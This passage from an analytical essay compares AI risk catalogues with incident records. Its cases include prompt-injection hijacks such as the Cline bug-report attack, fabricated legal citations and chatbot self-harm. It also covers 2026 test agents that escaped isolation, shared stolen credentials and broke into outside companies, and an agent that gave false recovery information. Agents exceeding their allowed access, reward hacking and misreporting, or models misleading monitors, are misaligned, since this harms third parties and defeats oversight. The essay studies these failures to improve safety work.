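By then, people had begun using the technique outside laboratories. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. In a more damaging case in February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of the coding assistant Cline that installed another AI agent on users' computers. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that an instruction in the title of a public bug report could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's reports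 and expose the keys Cline used to publish software. Kumar and colleagues record a realized harm that appears to be the unauthorised release.

A team that waited for a record of serious harm would have waited about three years after the research paper. OWASP's catalogue included this kind of failure much sooner, though its volunteers relied on researchers who had already discovered it.

### Fabricated legal citations

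The catalogues covered invented legal precedents less specifically. In December 2021 Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues published *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, a taxonomy of 21 risks. One was material harm from false or poor information, with medicine and law as examples. The legal example concerned ordinary people who might break the law after getting bad advice, and did not suggest that a lawyer would submit precedents invented by a model to a judge.

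A more closely related incident occurred in November 2022, when Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. Users had found that it made up papers and attributed them to real researchers. Someone at a law firm could have asked whether a model would also make up court cases, but only if they had seen news about scientific software.

In the best-known early case, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief on March 1, 2023, citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. In June the judge fined Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000. OWASP's August 2023 list had an entry on overreliance, and the November 2024 edition explicitly mentioned fabricated court cases.

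The 2021 taxonomy described the mechanism early, but OWASP's list didn't include the detail that suggested a control, checking each citation before filing it, until more than a year after the harm, when lawyers hardly needed it. The general warning had been available to thousands of lawyers who did not infer the specific one from it, though the inference is easy to make in hindsight.

### Chatbots and self-harm

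Researchers had tested how machines respond to suicidal users years before ChatGPT. In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence, and Physical Health* (2016), Miner, Milstein and colleagues found that four phone assistants responded inconsistently and incompletely. Some referred a user who mentioned suicide to a helpline, and others did not recognise the problem. In October 2020 the French company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical chatbot. When a pretend patient asked whether he should kill himself, GPT-3 told him he should. Weidinger and colleagues included this example in their taxonomy a year later, which made the entry unusually concrete.

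In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died in February 2024 after talking to Character.AI's chatbots for months, and his mother sued the company that October.

The earlier tests looked for a single bad answer, but the families in these cases described a relationship that developed over weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company that acted on Nabla's test would probably have built a filter for dangerous replies, and might never have tested how its chatbot behaved after several hundred messages.

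The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues had a separate entry about people trusting systems that seem human. Both parts of the later failure were in the taxonomy, but a reader had to put them together. ATLAS would not have helped, because these cases had no attacker.

### AI agents that entered outside companies' systems

The fourth history is the most recent, and companies have published unusually detailed accounts of it. In 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of companies that were not involved in the tests.

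The largest case is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, agents in training turned an internal server that supplied software packages into a message board. They also used the server to reach the internet, although their own machines were supposed to have no internet access. In July, agents facing very hard hacking exercises rebuilt the message board, shared stolen passwords and keys, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software required more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

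OpenAI detected the activity on July 19 and disclosed its role two days later. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. In each incident, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

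Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers soon found similar incidents of their own.

The mechanism does not appear to be new. OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to *reward hacking*, in which a system finds an unintended way to get credit for a task. Its example from a decade ago is a boat-racing program that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same connection in Scientific American and doubts that "going rogue" is a helpful description: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Anthropic likewise concludes that its incidents were more severe than earlier ones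 but were not a new kind of misalignment.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) also describes a close precedent, a hacking exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from its logs. It stayed inside OpenAI's test environment, and nobody was harmed. An analyst could have learned most of the path from that event, which combined an impossible exercise, a persistent model and a mistake in the surrounding infrastructure. Before the July disclosures, the security company Irregular also warned that an agent could take offensive actions without instructions from its designers or an attacker.

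Earlier cases of agents in separate tests building their own message board are harder to find. OpenAI thinks the behavior carried over from training in which agents were meant to cooperate. The message board may be new, while the rest looks like a new combination of old faults.

Anthropic's account of its incidents changed over time. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After more analysis, the company said that Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and that the company itself had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. An analyst who read only the July account would have noted the need to check the network settings. The later account also gives a reason to test how a model behaves when those settings are wrong.

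### Whether OWASP's agent list had described it

OWASP published its Top 10 for AI agents in December 2025, a month before the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), presents the list as a response to incidents and gives a named example for six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak for "agent goal hijack". The other four, among them insecure communication between agents, have no named example and so depend more on foresight.

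The scope of "Rogue agents", the entry that seems the obvious match for the 2026 events, is unclear. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author sat on the list's review board, quotes a definition that covers "malicious or compromised" agents, but nobody had compromised the agents at OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft says the entry also includes agents that drift. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit deletion as their example, although it had no attacker either.

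OWASP's companion document, *Agentic AI* (2025), comes closer. One of the 17 threats it lists is misaligned and deceptive behaviour, which can arise "without direct malicious input" when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. The recommended controls include policy restrictions, human confirmation of high-risk actions, and monitoring. The entry on communication between agents fits less well because it concerns attackers who tamper with messages, whereas OpenAI's agents were using a channel that should not have existed.

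So OWASP had described the general kind of failure, but not how it would happen. Its entry on misaligned behaviour would not lead a reader to examine a package server or ask what an agent does when its exercise has no solution. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* similarly criticises both OWASP lists for giving little detail on how attacks unfold and being hard to turn into controls. Cisco offers a competing framework, but the criticism fits this case.

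The most useful control appears elsewhere on OWASP's list. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP recommends isolated environments and limits on outgoing connections under "tool misuse". Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Since the company already meant to isolate them, reading the list would have helped only if it had prompted someone to check that the isolation worked.

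Both companies also had safeguards in their public products that they had switched off or not applied in internal tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Perhaps the larger mistake was answering Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", too narrowly, since a test of an AI system is also a system that can hurt people.

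| Failure | Early warning | Early catalogue entry | Early recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023, with a similar attack path | February 2026, an unauthorised software release |
| Fabricated legal citations | December 2021, in general terms | December 2021 in general terms, November 2024 explicitly | March 2023 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | March 2016 | December 2021, for a single bad answer | March 2023, when a death was reported |
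| Agents entering outside systems during tests | September 2024, inside a test environment | December 2025, in general terms | January 2026 |

In all four histories, a warning came before serious harm, often by years. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because anyone who knows how a story ended can search old papers for a sentence that seems to predict it, and will skip the warnings that came to nothing. We also cannot calculate a success rate from four famous cases.

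### A fair test of foresight

A better test would fix the sources before looking at the outcomes. Researchers could take a catalogue and an incident database as they stood on one date, say December 31, 2025, and assess how well each had prepared a reader for incidents that occurred afterwards.

Coders would need a stricter standard than whether an incident fits an entry, since a vague entry fits almost anything. They could grade each entry as no match, a general category match, a description of the incident's path, or a description detailed enough to suggest a control that would have prevented or limited the harm. Only the last grade should count as useful foresight. OWASP's 2023 example would arguably get the top grade for EchoLeak, and "rogue agents" would get a general category match for the 2026 testing incidents.

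Coders who know what happened will tend to see the control as obvious. To reduce this hindsight bias, one group of analysts could write controls from the frozen catalogue and another from the frozen database, both for the same kinds of system and before seeing any later incident. A separate panel would then judge whether each control would have worked, without knowing which source it came from. Both groups should have the same number of hours and write the same number of controls. Otherwise, a catalogue with 1,725 risks would score better simply because it lists so many, even if no real team could act on it.

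Suppose the panel judges 100 later incidents. Both the catalogue and the database suggested an adequate control for 40 of them, the catalogue alone for 20, the database alone for 10, and neither for 30. The catalogue's total is 60 and the database's is 50, but only the 30 incidents where exactly one succeeded help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about 10% of the time, so 100 incidents would be too few to settle a difference of this size.

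The choice of later incidents could also decide the result. Using only incidents reported in the press would favour a database built from press reports. Researchers would also need incidents from company logs, vulnerability disclosures and customer complaints, and should report results separately for accidents and attacks. They should also count how many suggested controls addressed none of the later incidents, although a control may seem unnecessary only because nobody recorded the attack it stopped.

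Nobody appears to have published a test like this. Kumar and colleagues come closest for the OWASP agent list, because their registry includes records disclosed up to September 2026. But many records are older than the list, some labels came from rules written to fit the list, and a general match was enough to count. A test could reasonably start with the records from the nine months after the list's publication, if new coders judged them blind.

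### What hospitals found when they compared the two

Hospitals have tried to predict failures for longer, often using *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), and some have compared their predictions with incident reports. In FMEA, a team maps a process such as giving a drug, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect.

*Validating FMEA Output against Incident Learning Data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) analysed how a radiotherapy department planned a precise, high-dose treatment. The team identified 63 possible failures. The department's reporting system had recorded 33 relevant near misses in two and a half years. Only 20 failures were on both lists. In the terms used for AI catalogues, incident coverage was 61% (20 of 33) and entry coverage was 32% (20 of 63).

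| | Number of failures | Share of all 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Found only by advance analysis | 43 | 57% |
| Found by both | 20 | 26% |
| Found only in incident reports | 13 | 17% |

The 13 failures the team had missed were significantly less severe on average than the ones it had identified. This is encouraging for advance analysis, but the severity scores came from the same kind of expert judgment as the analysis. Some of the 43 failures without a report may be serious dangers that had not yet occurred, and others may never occur.

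*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Outputs: Are They Valid?* (2012), a British study by Shebl, Franklin and Barber, was less encouraging. It checked two hospital teams' analyses of how staff used the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin against the hospital's incident database. The teams had not listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. As clinicians who worked with the drugs, they surely knew that patients sometimes miss a dose, but they may have considered it too ordinary to mention. AI teams risk a similar omission if they concentrate on threats such as poisoned training data and forget that the chatbot gives wrong answers.

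*Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of workshop run on the same day for a clinic that managed blood-thinning drugs. One found 61 risks and the other 72, and each missed more than half of what the other found. Neither list overlapped much with the risks already known from investigations of past events, staff interviews and management discussions.

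These studies support using more than one source, but they are imperfect evidence about AI. Hospital teams started from a map of their own process, not from a catalogue written by outsiders. The incident reports already existed when the teams did their analyses, so the studies tested whether people could reconstruct known failures, not whether they could predict later ones. Hospital procedures also change more slowly than an AI agent, which may get a new model and three new tools in a month.

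### Deriving failures from the control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for systems in which accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. It doesn't require a list of past incidents or a catalogue of threats. Leveson and John Thomas set out its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

The analyst first decides which losses matter and which states of the system could lead to them. For the furniture shop, one loss is a customer not receiving furniture she has paid for, and one dangerous state is an order book that doesn't match what customers want. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. In the shop, managers instruct clerks, clerks instruct the assistant, and the assistant changes the order database. Arrows pointing down show commands, and arrows pointing up show the information that comes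 back.

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. The handbook gives four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for "cancel this order" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A customer cancels in time, but the assistant never passes this on, and the shop delivers and charges her |
| Somebody gives it when it is unsafe | The assistant cancels a genuine order that looks like a duplicate |
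| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant cancels an order before confirming that the replacement is in stock |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A clean-up fails halfway, leaving some customers with two orders and others with none |

The last step is to ask why each of these could happen. The assistant may have wrong information about the order book, or a clerk may be editing the same order at the same time. The database may also report "done" without showing which customer's order was removed. Neither of the shop's earlier analysts had thought of a missed cancellation or a half-finished clean-up, because they had looked for harmful actions and a missing action is easy to overlook.

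The method also draws attention to information that fails to reach the right person. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed. An analyst using STPA would have asked what the person with the power to stop a test needs to know and who tells them. It's impossible to know whether the answer in May would have been good enough.

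Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older engineering methods, STPA found everything the others did and more. In some cases, a real accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is close to a fair test of foresight, and better evidence than any available for AI catalogues. But the claim comes from the method's developers, and the comparisons were made in other industries and did not include either of the starting lists that AI teams use.

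STPA's main drawback is the labour it requires. The shop's assistant can pay a refund, cancel an order, change an order's contents, change an address and answer a question. Checking these five commands for four kinds of fault gives the analyst 20 questions. If the answers depend on three yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a clerk is asking or a stock count is under way, the 20 questions become 160 cases. An agent that can write its own commands has no fixed set of commands to analyse. The handbook claims that STPA takes less time than older engineering methods, but those methods are also exhaustive, and working through a ten-entry list is much quicker.

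The analysis also doesn't show which scenarios are common. It depends on people who know how the organisation really works, and on a diagram with the right boundary. If nobody includes the package server, the analysis will miss the message board. STPA also partly relies on a taxonomy, since its four kinds of unsafe command are a small checklist. They are general enough to apply to a system nobody has built before, but an analyst would struggle to use them to anticipate an instruction hidden in a photograph without already knowing that models follow such instructions.

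### Catastrophic failures

An incident database will have no entry for an AI system that causes thousands of deaths until one has done so. Waiting for a recorded incident is reasonable for failures such as bad refunds, but it is indefensible when the first incident could be this severe.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a catastrophe has probability *p* in each year that a system operates, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A thousand system-years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a probability of 0.3% a year. At that rate, a thousand systems would have about three catastrophes a year. The calculation also assumes that next year's systems resemble last year's, which is doubtful for AI.

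Incident evidence can still come from *precursors*, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators have used them for decades. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading readings led operators to cut back the emergency cooling, but they recovered in time. A similar sequence at Three Mile Island in March 1979 destroyed much of the reactor's core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now reviews events at power plants, estimates how likely each was to lead to core damage, and counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

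In simplified form, the calculation is

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × chance that the remaining barriers fail.

Engineers can estimate the second number for a reactor because they know its barriers and have tested many of them, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and its agents gained administrator access to an internal research cluster before the company stopped them. Analysts have to use judgment to assess how much further the agents could have gone, or would have tried to go.

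The less dramatic precursors may be more useful because there should be more of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August, none of which officials processed. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. Neither event was close to a catastrophe, but in both an agent went beyond its test and acted in the real world without anyone telling it to.

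Collecting such events is still new. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The guidance also has a separate category for near misses. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and the inclusion of events during training, testing and internal use. The 2026 testing incidents became public mostly because companies, victims and government testers chose to disclose them.

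Precursors could be least informative about the worst cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which the AI system works against the people trying to contain it. Such a system would have reason to avoid leaving precursors. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its incidents. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor, like the model, accepted the argument that the model was in a simulation. If a model can mislead a monitor apparently without trying to, a lack of alarms is not strong evidence of safety.

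Laboratory demonstrations provide evidence that can't be found in incident records. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this demonstration more worrying than the testing incidents. A catalogue can include the danger before anyone releases such a worm, but it can't show how likely a release is.

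### The objection that unrecorded threats invite speculation

A sceptic can reasonably object that people can imagine an unlimited number of failures, and that no record exists to prove them wrong. A team that takes every imagined threat seriously will have less time for failures that have already happened, such as a chatbot cancelling customers' orders. Frightening stories also spread more widely than dull ones, and companies that sell defences have a motive to imagine threats.

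OWASP's *Agentic AI* illustrates misaligned behaviour with a military simulation in which an AI drone "reportedly" treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle, with lethal results. The story comes from a US Air Force colonel's talk in May 2023. He explained within days that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The scenario was a thought experiment, but it was still in OWASP's document two and a half years later.

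The best reply is to hold imagined threats to a higher standard rather than exclude them. Whoever proposes one should be able to list the steps that lead to the harm and say which of them someone has demonstrated. For the furniture shop, "the assistant might turn against us" fails this test, but "the assistant might cancel orders during the stock count, because only a written instruction forbids it" passes. An engineer can check the second threat on a copy of the database in an hour. A threat that nobody can test may still deserve attention if the harm would be enormous, but whoever proposes it should say that the case rests on argument.

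The burden a control imposes also matters. A control that also prevents recorded failures needs little support from speculation about new threats. Ordinary security incidents alone would have justified limiting what a test machine can connect to, whatever anyone believed about agents with goals of their own. A burdensome control that helps against only one imagined threat should need much better evidence.

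The drone story is poor evidence, but the idea behind it, that an agent might treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, was worth testing. Anthropic's release tests had never included a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution and conflicting signs about whether the targets were real. After the incidents, the company built one. The model involved in its most serious incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

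## Combining catalogues with incident evidence

Anthropic built its new test from its own incidents and can run it on models that have had none, which is one way to combine incident evidence with planning ahead. A team can also rank a catalogue's entries by the incident evidence for them, revise the catalogue when incidents do not fit it, or reopen a finished threat model when a similar system fails.

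### Ranking a catalogue by incident evidence

ATLAS has too many techniques for a small team to examine with equal care. Its website now lets users filter techniques by the three maturity grades, and Cunningham and Dotter present this filter as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. A team can go through the whole catalogue, drop the techniques that cannot apply to its system, and start with the remaining ones that attackers have already used. OWASP does some of this ranking for its readers by combining data with practitioners' votes.

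In its February report on the AI assistant OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped four cases to ATLAS, looked for recurring techniques, and used the maturity of an attack "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". This is a weak proxy because a single attack anywhere is enough to give a technique the top maturity grade. All four cases were also exercises by researchers, so the recurring techniques may be the ones researchers like to demonstrate.

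If the furniture shop's analyst set the filter to "realized", the threat of a false policy planted in a customer review would disappear, because MITRE grades RAG poisoning as only demonstrated. The wrongly cancelled orders would not appear at any setting, because no attacker causes them. It is safer to use incident evidence to rank the threats, and to delete one only when the diagram or a checked assumption rules it out. The ranking should also depend on the harm and on the time and money the control requires. The shop can probably keep reviews out of its policy search with an afternoon's work, which is worth doing even if no criminal has tried the attack.

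Incidents can also supply details that a catalogue lacks, such as victims' losses. For example, the damages Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt give the shop a rough idea of what one piece of wrong advice might cost.

### Revising the catalogue when incidents do not fit

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used news articles to extend MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, a catalogue of 831 measures drawn from 13 frameworks and sorted into four categories and 23 subcategories. To see how organisations respond to incidents in practice, they collected 9,705 articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and AIAAIC. A language model, GPT-5-mini, found descriptions of a response in 6,893 of them.

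The model then drafted categories for these responses in batches. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's taxonomy by hand and sorted the ones that did not match into nine new subcategories. Seven of these belong to four new categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and "avoidance and denial". When the model labelled all the responses, 9,629 of its 23,994 labels (40%) were in the new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion because they divide the new labels by the 14,365 labels in the existing subcategories.

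The original frameworks mostly list what an organisation should do as a matter of policy, while journalists report what happened after a failure, so the 40% does not mean that the frameworks missed two fifths of the useful remedies. A fine or a lawsuit may make other companies more careful, but the shop cannot adopt one as a control. It can learn more from the withdrawals. Popchanovska and colleagues report that Air Canada suspended its chatbot. Neither of the shop's analysts had worked out who could switch off the refund tool on a Saturday night, or how clerks would pay refunds until it was back.

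The category "Avoidance and denial" covers responses in which an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that any harm occurred. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that these responses limit liability rather than reduce the harm. The category helps describe how companies behave, but it does not belong on a list of remedies.

The data cannot answer the paper's title question of what works, because the researchers did not check whether the same failure recurred after each response. They also counted articles, so an event with heavy coverage could count many times. They reviewed 300 of the model's classifications and improved the prompts until they were satisfied. Different prompts changed each category's share of the labels by only 1% to 3%, which shows that the model was consistent but does not rule out consistent errors.

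A team that revises its own catalogue has to decide when to add an entry for an incident that fits no existing one. Adding one for every such incident would soon make the catalogue as long as the incident database. A reasonable rule is to add an entry only if the incident requires a control that the team would not have identified from the existing entries.

### Turning incidents into tests

A team can also recreate the conditions of an incident and see what its own system does. Kumar and colleagues report that their incident registry now supplies starting points for a red-teaming method that generates attack scenarios from a taxonomy of seven domains. The incidents make the scenarios more realistic, and the taxonomy makes them more varied. MITRE has instead started from its ATLAS catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that act out ATLAS techniques, beginning with prompt injection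 against organisations' chatbots. The scripts work with a choice of models.

The shop can use the database deletion at Replit to improve its test of whether the assistant cancels genuine orders that look like duplicates. An engineer first disconnects a copy of the order book from the warehouse and the payment company, then checks that the connection is closed, because the AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so during tests. The engineer then puts the stock-count rule in the assistant's instructions and asks it to tidy up the copy.

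The engineer should judge the result by checking the database rather than relying on the agent's report, because the Replit agent gave its user false information about recovery. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, also inspects the state of the environment after the agent has finished. The engineer can then use the catalogue to vary the test, for example by hiding an instruction in an order's delivery notes.

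One successful run proves little, because the same model can behave differently each time. Even 20 successful runs don't rule out frequent failures. If the assistant cancelled genuine orders in 14% of clean-ups, it would still get through 20 runs without a mistake about 5% of the time.

Public records often lack the details needed to recreate an incident, such as which tools the agent could use, so a tester has to guess them. A developer can also pass the test without fixing the problem, by adding a line to the instructions about orders that look like duplicates. The assistant would still be able to cancel hundreds of orders. The shop should hide some variants of the test from whoever writes the instructions, and should treat a pass as evidence only about the conditions it tested.

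### Reopening a threat model when a similar system fails

Threat models go out of date, and a failure elsewhere can be a good reason to review one. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in similarly prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

MITRE now publishes rapid response reports for this purpose. The first appears to be its OpenClaw report, published on February 9, 2026, six days after the latest of the four cases it covers. For each technique involved, MITRE lists the underlying weakness, the technique's maturity and possible defences. For three techniques, including one that changes the agent's own security settings, the defences were "still under investigation". A team that acts on such a report should check it again later.

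The furniture shop shares some of the weaknesses described in the OpenClaw report, although it might ignore the report because it does not use OpenClaw. OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons together without marking which to trust. The shop's document store similarly mixes company policies with customer reviews.

The shop should therefore decide, before the next incident, which conditions make an incident "similar". It could reopen its threat model whenever harm comes from an agent that reads text from strangers and can change records without approval. This test would include the customer-support chatbot that gave away control of an account but exclude a crash by a self-driving car. The shop also needs to reopen the threat model when its own system changes, such as when it adds a tool or the supplier releases a new version.

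This approach works poorly when incidents are reported too often or not at all. News about AI agents could prompt a review at the shop every week, so someone should first spend a few minutes checking each incident's conditions against the diagram and start a full review only if they match. Failures that nobody publishes will never trigger a review, which is a reason to hold one on a fixed date as well.

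### How much to learn from silence

Suppose the shop's analyst finds the planted-review threat in a catalogue but no report of it from any similar shop. The lack of reports should lower the estimate of the danger more if people are likely to report such a failure and their reports are likely to reach a database.

Let λ be the average number of times a year that the failure happens to one system. λ is unknown, so experts describe their beliefs about it with a *gamma distribution*, a curve that gives a weight to each positive value. It has a shape α and a rate β, and its mean is α/β. Here α is 2 and β is 4 system-years, where a system-year is one system in use for one year, so the mean is 0.5 failures a year. The experts are roughly as confident as if they had seen two failures in four system-years.

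Ten similar shops then run their assistants for a year, which gives *t* = 10 system-years and produces *k* reports. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counting such events. If each failure has a chance *r* of reaching the record, the experts' updated beliefs form another gamma distribution, with shape α + *k* and rate β + *rt*. The new mean is

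estimated failures per system-year = (α + *k*) ÷ (β + *rt*).

With no reports, *k* is 0. If people report every failure, *r* is 1 and the mean falls from 0.5 to 2/14, or about 0.14. If they report one failure in ten, *r* is 0.1 and the mean falls only to 2/5, or 0.4. At that rate, ten years without a report count as much as one year under full reporting, and the shop would need 100 such years to bring the mean down to about 0.14.

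| Reports in ten system-years | Estimate if people report every failure | Estimate if people report one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/14 = 0.14 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 1 | 3/14 = 0.21 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 3 | 5/14 = 0.36 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

A single report can therefore lower or raise the estimated failure rate, depending on what share of failures people report. The experts expected about five failures in ten system-years. If people report every failure, one report is fewer than expected, so the estimate falls. If they report only one failure in ten, five failures would produce half a report on average, so one report raises the estimate above its starting point.

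The mean also understates how much the reporting rate matters. The experts' initial beliefs imply a 41% chance that λ is above 0.5. Ten system-years without a reported incident reduce this to less than 1% if every incident is reported, but only to 29% if one in ten is.

In practice, the analyst does not know *r* either. Suppose she starts by considering it equally likely that all failures are reported and that only one in ten is. Ten system-years with no recorded failures are much more likely under the lower reporting rate, so after observing them she should assign that rate a probability of about 89%. Averaged over both rates, her estimate is about 0.37 failures a year, close to the estimate for one-in-ten reporting alone.

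The statistical model assumes that all ten shops face the same steady risk, which would be false if some kept reviews out of their policy search or if the AI model's supplier released a new version halfway through the year. It also assumes that failures are independent, but one fraudster could attack all ten shops in the same week. Accounting for false reports would require another term in the formula. When reporting is poor, the result depends mostly on the experts' initial estimate. If they had started with a rate of 40 instead of 4, that estimate would have been 0.05, and ten system-years without a report would have barely changed it.

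Srivastava and Sah recommend the same general approach of starting from what is known about a field and updating as incident data accumulate. The arithmetic does not supply a reliable reporting rate, but to use it, a team has to write down the rate it is assuming. A team that deletes a threat because it found no incidents is implicitly assuming that *r* is close to 1.

### Europe's Code of Practice

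The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines a fixed list of risks with incident evidence. It is voluntary, and AI developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

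The chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, but the work is much the same. Developers identify risks, write scenarios for them, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
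- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Each developer must also compile its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When compiling it, the developer must consider relevant information about serious incidents and near misses involving its own model and similar ones. It then analyses where each risk might come from, using lists of 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors, such as the model's access to tools and the level of human oversight.

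This division makes sense. It would be reckless to wait for an incident before addressing the four fixed risks, and incident evidence can reveal other risks that the drafters did not list.

After releasing a model, a developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office and repeat the full assessment if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must keep repeating the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

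The developer has much discretion, however. It decides which models are similar to its own, based on whatever information it has about its competitors. The Code lists incident databases among eight examples of where to look for information about a risk, but the examples are joined with "and/or", so a developer could probably comply without consulting an incident database.

The legal definition of systemic risk also excludes some well-documented harms, because a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, but a less advanced chatbot had already been involved in a reported suicide in March 2023. A developer could argue that such harm is not specific to its newest model, even if databases record many similar incidents.

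When a serious incident occurs, the developer must give the AI Office the chain of events, the causes and any safeguards that failed. Threat modelers rarely find these details in public databases, and the furniture shop will not see them unless someone publishes them. It is also too early to judge how well the Code works. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

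### Objections

A combined process takes more work than going through one list, because someone has to search for incidents, build tests and watch for new failures. The furniture shop has no security staff, but MITRE and OWASP already do some of the combining for everyone. The shop could work through the ten OWASP entries, look for incidents that resemble its three most expensive threats, and write down what would make it revisit the threat model. The Code similarly lets smaller companies use simplified procedures and lets any developer reuse assessments that still hold.

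Expert opinion also gives some support for using both kinds of evidence. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 measures. Two of the three that stood out were risk assessment before release and incident reporting with the sharing of security information. The experts assessed the measures separately and for large general-purpose models, so their opinions do not show that combining them would be worthwhile for a small organization.

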